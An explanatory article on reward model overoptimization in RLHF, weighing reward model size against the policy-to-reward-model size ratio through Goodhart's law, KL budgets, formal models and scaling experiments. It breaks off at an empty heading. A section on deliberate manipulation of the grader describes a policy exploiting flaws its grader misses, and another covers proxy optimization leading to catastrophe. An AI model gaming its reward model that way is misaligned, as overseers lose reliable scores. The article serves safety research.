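# Reward model size versus the policy-to-reward-model size ratio as the driver of overoptimization

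## What overoptimization is, and two claims about model size

Reward model overoptimization occurs when training a language model to earn higher scores starts to make its answers worse. The scores usually come from a reward model, a second neural network trained on people's comparisons of answers, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. The language model being trained is called the policy. Early in training, the score and the true quality of the policy's answers rise together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the quality falls. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

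Researchers measure the size of the policy and the reward model in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers want to know whether a reward model of a given size is safe to train against regardless of the policy's size, or whether a larger policy needs a larger reward model.

### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a version that follows instructions. Hired labellers first wrote example answers, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The labellers then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers trained a reward model to reproduce the rankings. Finally, the developers used reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce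 answers that the reward model scored highly.

To build the reward model, the developers took the language model they had just trained, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and had the network output a single number instead. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. For each pair, training pushes down the quantity

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

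Here x is the prompt, y_w is the answer the labeller preferred, y_l is the other answer, r is the reward model's score, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is a function that turns any number into a probability. The difference between two scores therefore estimates the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. A difference of 0 means an even chance, 1 means a 73% chance, and 2 means an 88% chance. The loss depends only on score differences, so the zero point is arbitrary and developers set it afterwards.

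A reward model predicts labellers' choices fairly well on the kind of answers it was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models predicted the choices of labellers outside the training group 69.6% of the time, while the training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The predictions become less reliable when the policy produces answers unlike those in the training data.

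In reinforcement learning the policy produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (here proximal policy optimization, or PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, had used the same method two years earlier to train models that summarize Reddit posts. They subtracted a penalty from each score:

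R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β·log[π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β sets how heavily the penalty counts. The penalty lowers the reward for an answer that has become much more probable than it was at the start. One purpose is to keep the policy near the answers the reward model was trained on.

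Stiennon and colleagues varied β to produce policies ranging from lightly to heavily optimized, then asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with ones people had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labellers' ratings fell further and further below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores were anti-correlated with human preference. Nearly all later measurements replace the human judges with a model. The training curve alone doesn't show the decline. In the typical run described in the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, a teaching text, the training reward keeps climbing, and only separate evaluations reveal the peak and the decline. The answers that earn the extra reward may be longer and more confident in tone without being more helpful.

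### Best-of-n and KL distance

A developer can optimize against a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n answers from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. The method is crude but strong. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that best-of-64 beat reinforcement learning for WebGPT, a model that browses the web to answer questions.

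*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a policy with 1.2 billion parameters (1.2B) answers the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A reward model with 12 million parameters (12M) picked the best of n answers, and a much larger model gave a better estimate of their quality. At n = 10, the small model picked "A sponge", which it scored 0.23 and the large model scored 0.48. At n = 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which it scored 0.90 and the large model scored −0.34. At n = 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that both models scored highly. Results for single questions are noisy, and the rise and fall in the large model's score is clear only in averages over many questions.

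To compare light optimization with heavy, researchers need a measure of how much of it they have applied. The usual one is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the optimized policy from the initial one, or KL distance for short. It is the average, over answers y that the optimized policy π produces, of

log[π(y|x) / π_init(y|x)]

where π_init is the initial policy. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The distance is zero when nothing has changed. OpenAI offers a helpful special case: if optimization amounts to redrawing until an answer falls in some chosen subset, the KL distance is minus the log of the probability of that subset. Keeping only the top 1% of answers thus costs log 100, or 4.6 nats.

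Best-of-n does something close to keeping the top 1/n of answers, which would cost log n. The formula in general use is slightly lower:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The KL distance between best-of-n sampling and the initial policy is log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive this, let u be the fraction of the initial policy's answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, it has density n·u^(n−1), which is also the factor by which best-of-n raises that answer's probability. The KL distance is the average of the log of this factor, log n + (n − 1)·E[log u], and for the best of n the average of log u is −1/n. The distance is about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 nats for n = 60,000, so adding about four nats takes sixty times as many samples. OpenAI reports that in tasks such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically covered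 roughly 10 nats before true quality began to drop.

The derivation assumes that no two of the n samples are the same answer. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true distance. If a policy has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, the true distance cannot exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when n² times the probability of the likeliest answer is far below 1, so it suits long free-form answers much better than one-word ones.

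KL distance has a more serious limit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more of it than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, and they warn against using it to compare the two. Within one method, it works well as a budget. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) have the policy maximize the reward model's score subject to a cap K on the KL distance. As K increases, true quality first grows like √K, then stalls or declines.

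### A model in place of the labellers

Locating the peak takes many quality judgments, because preferences between similar answers differ by small margins, each point on a curve needs many labels, and fitting a curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues avoided the expense by using a model in place of human labellers. They took the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, called it the gold reward model, and defined its score as the true quality of an answer. They drew pairs of answers from the policy, marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and collected 100,000 such comparisons, holding back a tenth for testing. The rest were used to train proxy reward models of 3M to 3B parameters, between a two-thousandth and a half of the gold model's size. They then optimized policies against a proxy and tracked the gold score during optimization.

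The gold model is normally much larger than the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that human preferences are too complex for a network of finite size to capture, and that a gold model far more capable than the proxy reproduces this mismatch. Gao and colleagues shifted all scores so that the initial policy averaged 0, set the variance of the gold scores to 1, and recalibrated the proxies. These steps make the difference between a proxy score and a gold score meaningful.

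The design is still standard. Aouad and colleagues used a 70B gold model, proxies of 0.6B to 4B and a fixed 4B policy, with up to 300,000 comparisons. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32B gold model on Reddit users' votes on short stories and used it to label comparisons for proxies of 0.6B to 14B. Their reward models compare two stories and pick the better one instead of returning a number. In all these experiments, "true quality" means agreement with the gold model, which is only a rough measure of what people want.

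### The two claims as one equation

The absolute-size claim is that overoptimization depends on the reward model's size, not the policy's. The reasoning is that optimization exploits errors in the reward model, and a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons has fewer of them. On this view, the policy only supplies the answers that optimization selects from.

The size-ratio claim is that the ratio of policy parameters to reward model parameters drives overoptimization. On this view, a more capable policy has more ways to get a high score with outputs that the reward model cannot tell from good work. This intuition is common but usually stated informally. For instance, a comment on the forum post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* suggests that errors might stay small if the reward model is "as smart as the policy" and developers keep updating it with fresh data. Gao and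 colleagues had also thought that a larger policy might overoptimize substantially faster.

Both claims fit into one equation:

overoptimization = c + a·log(reward model size) + b·log(policy size)

Under both claims, a is negative. The absolute-size claim implies that b is zero, while the size-ratio claim implies that b = −a, which reduces the right-hand side to c + b·log(size ratio).

Doubling only the reward model reduces overoptimization by the same amount under either claim, so experiments that vary only the reward model's size can't distinguish them. Doubling only the policy has no effect under the absolute-size claim but increases overoptimization under the size-ratio claim. Doubling both reduces overoptimization under the absolute-size claim and has no effect under the size-ratio claim. Other relationships are also possible. If b is between 0 and −a, the reward model must grow with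 the policy to keep overoptimization constant, but it can grow more slowly. If b is negative, larger policies overoptimize less.

The two claims have different implications for InstructGPT. Stiennon and colleagues had kept the policy and reward model the same size, a ratio of 1. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used only 6B reward models, partly to save computing power and partly because training at 175B could be unstable. These scored policies of 1.3B, 6B and 175B, giving size ratios of about 0.2, 1 and 29. If the absolute-size claim holds, all three policies were equally exposed to overoptimization. If the size-ratio claim holds, the 175B policy was more exposed than the 6B policy by b·log 29, or about 3.4b, and only a 175B reward model would have removed the difference.

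The equation is a simplification that assumes each doubling has a constant effect and that the effect of policy size doesn't depend on the reward model's size. It also holds everything else fixed, most importantly the number of comparisons, since a reward model trained on more data tolerates more optimization. It doesn't specify which quantity goes on the left-hand side.

### Four measures of overoptimization

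Researchers have put at least four different quantities there.

The KL distance at which the gold score peaks shows how far a policy can be optimized against the proxy before further optimization lowers the gold score. It is the measure closest to the definition of overoptimization, but it can only be used to compare runs that use the same optimization method.

The proxy-gold gap is the proxy score minus the gold score. Gao and colleagues interpret it as the shortfall between predicted and actual reward, and so as a sign of how far the policy is exploiting the proxy. But the gap can keep widening even if the gold score never peaks and falls. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then, by a formula that Gao and colleagues prove, the gold score rises by exactly half as much as the proxy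 score, however far optimization goes.

The fall from peak to end is the highest gold score minus the gold score when training stops, so it depends on when training stops. In one run by Raychev and colleagues, a 4B policy trained against a 4B reward model that reasons in writing before giving a verdict. They measured quality in Elo, the rating system from chess, computed from wins and losses between stories. The gold rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and was 501 at step 460, a fall of about 300 points, while the rating under the proxy rose from 1808 to 1971. Had they stopped at step 450, the fall would have been about 225 points. The proxy-gold gap has no meaning in this run because the two ratings come from separate fits with separate zero points.

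The training step of the peak is the easiest of the four to record, but it combines how far the policy can be optimized against the proxy before the peak with how quickly it gets there. If two policies both peak at a KL distance of 10 nats, but one gets there in half as many steps, they overoptimize equally in terms of KL distance, while the quicker one overoptimizes twice as fast in terms of steps. A developer with a fixed training schedule would notice the difference.

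A larger gap or a larger fall means more overoptimization, while a later peak means less, so the KL distance and the step of the peak need a minus sign in the equation. The values of a and b may differ across the four measures. For example, a policy's size could plausibly change the step of the peak without changing its KL distance.

All four differ from the policy's overall quality, which is the level of the gold score. For example, a small policy's gold score might start at 0, peak at 1.0 and end at 0.8, while a large policy's starts at 0.8, peaks at 1.5 and ends at 1.0. The large policy is better at every stage but also falls further from its peak, by 0.5 rather than 0.2. Policy size would look beneficial in a study that reports only final or peak scores, but harmful in one that measures the fall. Raychev and colleagues fit an equation of the form above, with the logarithms of both sizes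 on the right, but the left side is the gold rating near its peak. Their slopes describe how good the policies became, so they cannot be used as estimates of a and b.

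## How policy size could enter: formal models

The standard formal models of overoptimization do not include the policy's parameter count. Policy size can matter in them only indirectly, by changing something they do include, such as how much the policy's answers vary in quality. Most of these models also omit the reward model's size. They therefore cannot settle whether b is zero, but they show what would have to be true of larger policies for b to be nonzero.

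### Selection on noise

In the simplest model, used earlier in the example of a proxy-gold gap that widens while quality keeps rising, an answer's proxy score is its true quality X plus an independent error Z.

If X and Z both follow normal distributions, the best prediction of X from the sum X + Z is a straight line. Its slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, divided by the variance of X + Z. Because X and Z are independent, the covariance equals Var(X) and the variance equals Var(X) + Var(Z). So among answers with proxy score c, the average true quality is

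E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

The final fraction is the share of any gain in proxy score that is also a gain in true quality. With equal variances it is one half, as before. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for non-normal errors, provided they always stay within a narrow band.

The share depends on the spread of the policy's quality, Var(X), but not on its average quality, E[X], which sets the starting point. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this. Two policies are scored by the same proxy, whose errors have the same variance for both. The last three rows use the fact that the best of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean.

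| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true quality | 1 | 0.5 |
| Variance of the proxy's error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the proxy gain that is real | 67% | 50% |
| Proxy gain at best-of-1,000 | 3.97 | 3.24 |
| Gold gain at best-of-1,000 | 2.65 | 1.62 |
| Proxy-gold gap | 1.32 | 1.62 |

Policy B's answers vary less in quality, so it gains less from the same optimization and ends with a wider gap. Policy size can therefore matter by changing how much a policy's answers vary in quality, but the formula doesn't determine whether a larger policy overoptimizes more or less. A larger policy would overoptimize more, like policy B, if it answered nearly every question well, and less, like policy A, if it occasionally found excellent answers.

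Policy size could also affect Z, the reward model's error on one particular policy's answers. A larger policy may write answers whose faults are harder to detect, which would raise Var(Z). The size-ratio claim requires something like this, where errors grow with policy size and shrink with reward model size at matching rates. The formal model allows this but gives no reason to expect it.

In this model, quality never falls when the errors are normally distributed, so Gao and colleagues infer from the decline in their gold scores that either the errors have a different distribution or another effect is at work. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses errors that follow a power law, under which huge values are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. If the errors have a thicker tail than true quality, then among the highest-scoring answers,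 true quality falls as the proxy score rises, because a moderately high score usually belongs to a good answer but an enormous score almost always belongs to an answer with an enormous error. How soon true quality peaks then depends on how often the policy produces answers with enormous errors.

### The initial policy as a prior

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has an exact solution, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, use to explain what the penalty does. The objective is the average proxy score minus β times the KL distance from the initial policy. The policy that maximizes it is

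π*(y) = π_init(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / C

where C is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Each answer keeps its initial probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The proof takes one step. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β·log C − β·KL(π ‖ π*), where the second term is the KL distance between the chosen policy π and π*. Only that term depends on π, and it is zero only when π = π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that act over many steps.

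Suppose the initial policy gives answer A 90% of the time and answer B 10% of the time, and the proxy scores B one point higher. With β = 0.5, the penalty multiplies B's weight by e² ≈ 7.4, which raises its probability to 45%. With β = 0.1, the factor is about 22,000, and B's probability rises above 99.9%.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayesian inference, the rule for revising beliefs based on evidence. The initial policy is the prior belief, the scores are the evidence, and the optimized policy is the revised belief. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, even if the scores were perfect.

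Policy size enters this solution only through π_init. Gao and colleagues offer this as a possible reason why the two policies they compared overoptimized by about the same amount. They had trained both to imitate the same human-written answers, so a larger policy might only be a more accurate model of those answers. The exact solution concerns training with a penalty, and most of their runs had none. They extend the argument to those runs on the grounds that, in their experiments, the gold score depended only on the KL distance reached, whatever the penalty.

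The formula also shows how this explanation could fail. The derivative of π*'s gold score with respect to 1/β is the covariance between the proxy and gold scores of the policy's current answers. As β decreases, the gold score therefore rises as long as answers with higher proxy scores tend to be better, and it peaks when the covariance falls to zero. In the normal noise model, the covariance is Var(X) at every β, so the gold score never peaks.

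The point at which the tendency disappears depends on how often the initial policy gives answers that the proxy overrates. Suppose the proxy gives its highest score to a bad answer. If the initial policy gives that answer once in 1,000 attempts, moving all the probability onto it requires a KL divergence of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. If the initial policy gives it once in a million attempts, the required divergence is 13.8 nats, so this policy can be optimized much further before it always gives the bad answer. Larger policies typically start with higher gold scores, so their initial distributions differ from those of smaller policies. For b to be zero when the measure is the KL distance of the peak, the initial frequency of overrated answers must still be roughly the same across policy sizes.

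*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses the same formula to show how such an overrated answer can arise. In its example, three possible answers have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Labellers compare the first answer with the second 1,000 times, but with the third only once. Because their true rewards differ by only 1, the third answer has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, nothing in the data contradicts the result, and training the reward model to completion pushes the third answer's score infinitely far above the first's. The policy then converges on the third answer, which is worthless. The cause is too few comparisons of the third answer, and neither model's size plays any part. If the developer stops training the reward model earlier, the score stays finite, and the initial policy affects how much optimization it takes to reach the bad answer. With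 enough optimization, any policy that can produce that answer will converge on it.

The exact solution describes only the target of training. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target and failing to reach the right one, and they note that a network may be unable to represent π* exactly. A policy's size could therefore affect how closely it approaches the target and how many steps it takes. That would move the peak to a different training step even if its KL distance stayed the same. Best-of-n sampling avoids this problem because it doesn't train the policy.

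Korbak and colleagues concede that their account does not explain the experimental finding that the average proxy score rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance during training.

### A limit set by the comparisons

Aouad and colleagues derive a square root of the same kind, as an upper limit on the gain in true quality. They imagine a large pool of possible answers, each with a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool relevant. The developer has M comparisons, collected without knowing which prompt will come up, and the initial policy picks among the relevant answers without regard to quality. An optimized policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its average KL distance from the initial policy is at most K. Its average gain in true quality over the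 initial policy then satisfies

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The minimum combines two separate limits. The limit from K follows from a general inequality. For any positive t, a policy within K nats of the initial one can gain at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Best-of-n behaves in the same way. The best of n normal draws lies roughly √(2·log n) standard deviations above the mean, and selecting it moves the policy roughly log n nats from the initial one.

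M limits the policy's gain because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which on average at most 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. At most, a policy could pick the best of the compared answers, and the best of 2pM normal draws lies at most about √(2·log 2pM) standard deviations above the mean.

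For p = 0.001, an arbitrary value, the limit from the data is about 1.3σ with 600 comparisons and 3.6σ with 300,000. Doubling the number of comparisons to 600,000 raises it only to 3.8σ. With 300,000 comparisons, the two limits are equal at K = 6.4 nats, and a larger KL budget allows no further improvement.

If a developer selects about √(2M) answers and compares every pair of them, a policy that follows the resulting ranking achieves at least about 1/√2 of this limit, once K and the number of relevant compared answers are large. Aouad and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the same holds when the labels contain random mistakes.

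Neither model's size appears in the bound. The bound covers every method of learning from the comparisons, so it applies equally to a 0.6B proxy reward model and to one of unlimited size. The policy's size could enter through σ, the spread of true quality among the answers, which plays the same role as Var(X) in selection on noise.

The bound is also flat where real gold scores fall. In this model, the ideal proxy gives each answer its expected true quality given all the comparisons, so any policy's average proxy score equals its average gold score, and more optimization never lowers quality on average. A decline can therefore occur only when a reward model's scores depart from this ideal. The absolute-size claim is that a larger reward model might depart from it less. The size-ratio claim adds that a larger policy might produce more answers for which the departure is large.

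Aouad and colleagues tested only the data half of the bound. Their 4B policy wrote 600 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled 300 pairs per prompt. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then sampled 8,192 answers to each of 128 other prompts, computed the average gold score of best-of-n for values of n up to 8,192 (about 8 nats), and recorded the highest average. Finally, they checked which function of M, each with two free constants, best described how this peak gain grew.

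The bound predicts that the peak grows in proportion to √(log M). With noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks for the 0.6B proxy, 98.9% for the 1.7B proxy and 97.2% for the 4B proxy. For the 0.6B proxy, growth proportional to √M explained 80.3% and growth proportional to M explained 57.1%, so the peak clearly rises far more slowly than the number of comparisons. Growth proportional to log M explained 99.0%, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish it from √(log M) at that size, though they favoured √(log M) for the two larger proxies. When Aouad and colleagues added realistic noise, which changed 33.6% of the labels, √(log M) still explained about 95% to 96% of the variation for the two smaller proxies. The good fit doesn't require quality to be exactly normal, since the distributions had longer tails on the low side for the four prompts whose gold scores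 they examined.

These percentages don't compare reward model sizes. Each proxy had its own pair of constants, so a good fit at every size shows that the curve has the same shape, not that larger proxies peak higher or later. The experiment doesn't test policy size because the policy never changed. The size ratio fell from about 6.7 down to 1 only because the proxy grew, so the experiment can't separate the effect of reward model size from the effect of the ratio.

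### Failures outside the training data

Scott Garrabrant's forum post *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017) separates four ways in which optimizing a proxy can go wrong, and illustrates them with height and basketball. The regressional type is the same effect as selection on noise. Height correlates with basketball ability, but a random person seven feet tall will probably play worse than the best player, who is shorter. The extremal type occurs when extreme values of the proxy come from unusual circumstances. The tallest man on record, at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. The causal type occurs when someone changes the proxy in a way that has no effect on the goal, like a person who takes up basketball to grow taller. In the adversarial type, somebody with a different goal exploits the proxy, like an aspiring professional who lies about his height.

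*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives simple mathematical models of each type of Goodhart effect. As an example of a causal effect, if informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and the policy will then write longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect causal effects to look much like regressional ones in their experiments.

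They attribute most of the fall in the gold score to extremal effects. For example, if longer answers are always better in the comparisons used to train a reward model, the model scores length highly everywhere, including at lengths that no training answer reached and where more text no longer helps. Optimization then moves the policy's answers into that region. On this interpretation, a larger reward model helps because its scores are more accurate on unfamiliar answers. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that extremal effects are harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

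Policy size could affect overoptimization through extremal effects, but the direction is unclear. A larger policy might need less optimization to reach answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. It might also model human writing better and so keep producing answers similar to that data for longer.

In the model that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) present in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, catastrophe requires a capable agent. A designer's preferences over outcomes are too complex to write down, so the agent receives a fixed proxy, which may be a reward model trained on comparisons. The agent knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this leads to catastrophic outcomes, defined as those worse than a threshold no higher than what an agent with no knowledge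 would achieve. Acting at random is safe under these conditions, because bringing about an extreme outcome takes competence. For example, a coding agent that made random changes to an energy grid's software would struggle even to have one accepted. The paper also shows that limiting the agent's ability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes.

In this formal model, the policy's ability matters even though the agent isn't trying to deceive anyone, which counts against the absolute-size claim. But the model doesn't support the size-ratio claim either. The designer's protection depends on how much information the proxy contains about the true preferences, and the comparisons limit that amount. Enlarging the reward model without adding comparisons cannot raise the limit. The result also assumes unrestricted optimization, whereas a developer who limits the KL distance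 allows much less.

### Deliberate manipulation of the grader

Adversarial effects require an agent with a goal of its own. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest version, a regulator selects cases by a measure equal to the regulator's goal plus some other factor. The agent sees which measure the regulator has chosen and makes the other factor high in the cases that suit the agent. When the regulator then selects high-scoring cases, it serves the agent's goal too.

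A language model that did this would write answers to exploit weaknesses it had identified in its grader. In the noise model, Z would then depend on the policy's information about the grader. In the reweighting formula, the initial policy would already give more probability to overrated answers. Optimization would also make the manipulation easier because, as *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out, an adversary needs to control only the few cases with extreme proxy scores.

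Relative ability matters in this case because the policy must predict which flaws the grader will miss, and the grader must fail to notice them. A more capable policy finds more such flaws, and a more capable grader misses fewer. If doubling both sizes left the balance unchanged, b would equal −a and the size-ratio claim would hold. But that exact balance is an assumption. Parameter count is only a rough indicator of either ability, and checking an answer may be easier than writing one, in which case a grader could stay reliable while growing more slowly than the policy.

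Gao and colleagues judged their models too weak to carry out adversarial strategies, so they didn't expect manipulation in their experiments. They thought their fitted curves might break down once models were capable of it, and advised caution in extrapolating them. They also suggested that manipulation might appear suddenly, not as a gradual departure from the trend. Their finding that policy size made little difference is therefore weak evidence about policies capable of manipulation. An effect of policy size isn't proof of manipulation either. Raychev and colleagues report that larger policies peaked and declined earlier against one type of judge, but they identify no mechanism.

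## Experiments that change only the reward model's size

Later studies build on an experiment by Gao and colleagues, who varied the proxy reward model from 3M to 3B parameters while keeping the 6B gold model, a 1.2B policy and 90,000 comparisons fixed. They optimized against each proxy separately with best-of-n sampling and with PPO without a KL penalty. They left out two even smaller proxies because these did little better than guessing and did not fit the trend.

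The gold score rose and then fell, peaking at a shorter KL distance when the proxy was smaller. The size ratio fell from 400 to 0.4 across the sweep, but only because the proxy grew. The results therefore show that a is negative but don't determine b.

### Two curves and their peaks

Gao and colleagues looked for a formula that would describe all their runs. They worked with d = √KL, the square root of the KL distance, because KL behaves like a squared distance for small changes. The formula that fitted best depended on the method of optimization:

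best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gold score, which starts at 0 for the initial policy. The coefficient α describes how quickly the score rises, and β how quickly the losses build up. For best-of-n, the formula is α√KL − β·KL, so the gain grows with the square root of the KL distance, while the loss grows in proportion to the KL distance.

The slope of the reinforcement learning formula becomes infinite as d approaches zero at the start of training, which can't be right. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which has a finite slope at zero, but the new curve extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ). The best fits had small values of γ, where a power law is almost the same as the logarithm, so they kept the simpler logarithmic formula.

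Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, which is zero at d* = α/(2β), so the peak score is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β·log d − β, which is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so d* = exp(α/β − 1). At that distance, the bracket in the formula equals β, so the peak score is βd*.

The last two rows of this table use invented coefficients to show how sensitive each peak is to β.

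| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the peak, d* | α/2β | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/4β | βd* |
| Distance at which the gold score is back to 0 | 2d* | 2.72d* |
| Peak with α = 1, β = 0.5 | 0.50 at 1.0 nat | 1.36 at 7.4 nats |
| Peak with α = 1, β = 0.4 | 0.63 at 1.6 nats | 1.79 at 20 nats |

Cutting β by 20% raises the peak score by 25% for best-of-n and 32% for reinforcement learning. But it moves the peak to 2.7 times the original KL distance for reinforcement learning, compared with 1.6 times for best-of-n. A modest improvement in the reward model can therefore allow much more reinforcement learning before quality starts to fall.

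One caption in the paper gives the maximum best-of-n gold score as α/2β, but that is the distance d at which the maximum occurs. The maximum itself is α²/4β. The difference matters when reading predicted peak scores off that chart.

### How the coefficients change with size

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found that they could use the same α for every proxy, while β fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For best-of-n, both coefficients followed approximately logarithmic trends with proxy size, and β fell as the proxy grew.

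At d = 1, a KL distance of 1 nat, log d is zero and the reinforcement learning formula reduces to R = α. Because α is constant, the fitted curves for all proxy sizes pass through the same point there, and a larger reward model yields a higher R only beyond it. In these fits, size affects how long the gains last but not how much is gained over the first nat.

Gao and colleagues connect the two coefficients to types of Goodhart effect. Proxy scores rise roughly linearly with d, so they interpret the difference between that line's slope and α as the loss from selecting on noise. They interpret β as mainly the extremal effect, and its decrease with size as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. These interpretations rest on a fitted curve, and no separate measurement of the two effects supports them.

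The logarithmic trend also complicates the equation for the two claims, which assumes that each doubling of the reward model has the same effect. That is approximately true when the left-hand side is β, but not when it is the KL distance of the peak, whose logarithm is 2(α/β − 1). With α = 1, lowering β in equal steps from 0.5 to 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 to 106 nats, so each step has a larger effect than the one before. If the trend stayed linear, β would also reach zero at some finite size, and the gold score would never fall for reward models larger than that. The trend presumably bends before then, but we can't tell where from proxies of up to 3B parameters.

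### Testing the curve on unseen data

A formula chosen to fit existing data may fail on new data. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. When they then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, the gold scores agreed well with the curves they had already fitted. Their test of the reinforcement learning formula was weaker. They fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and extrapolated to the rest, but they had already seen complete runs when they chose the formula.

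They had less success fitting the proxy scores. For best-of-n, the scores looked roughly linear in d, but a straight line fitted them poorly, and extrapolations from short distances were too low for both methods. Their curves therefore predict the policy's quality more reliably than they predict the gap between proxy and gold scores.

The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of what a developer would gain by replacing the reward model during training. Suppose the developer splits the optimization into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each one. Each round covers a distance of d/k, so the total is

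R(d) = d(α − β·log d + β·log k)

With k rounds, the gain over a single round is βd·log k. The gain grows with β, so refreshing should help most when the reward model is small. Gao and colleagues derived this formula by assuming that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. They didn't test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become too short.

### The number of comparisons

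Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons while keeping the proxy at 12M parameters. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. The coefficients α and β varied less regularly than they had with reward model size, and Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the pattern. Aouad and colleagues later gave a formula for the peak score, which grows with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons.

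For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues tested every combination of proxy size and data size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of all sizes were barely better than guessing. Above that number they all improved, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Larger proxies did not need noticeably fewer comparisons to begin improving. This surprised the researchers because other experiments at OpenAI had suggested that they would. They warn that the result may be specific to their setup.

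The threshold might have existed because reward models need a minimum number of training steps, whatever the data. To test this, Gao and colleagues trained some proxies four times on the same 2,000 comparisons and others once on 8,000 different comparisons, so that both groups processed the same number of examples. A proxy that performs at chance has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693.

| Training data | Validation loss |
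|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

Repeating the data didn't change the gold score after optimization, while the extra comparisons improved it substantially. The proxies had lacked information that more training steps on the same data couldn't provide.

A larger reward model therefore brings almost no benefit below the threshold, and above it the benefit grows with the number of comparisons. The threshold may not be general. The curve that Aouad and colleagues fitted held from 600 comparisons upwards, and it would probably have fitted poorly if there had been a flat stretch up to 2,000. Their smallest proxy, however, had 0.6B parameters and came from a much more recent family of language models.

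### A replication with open models

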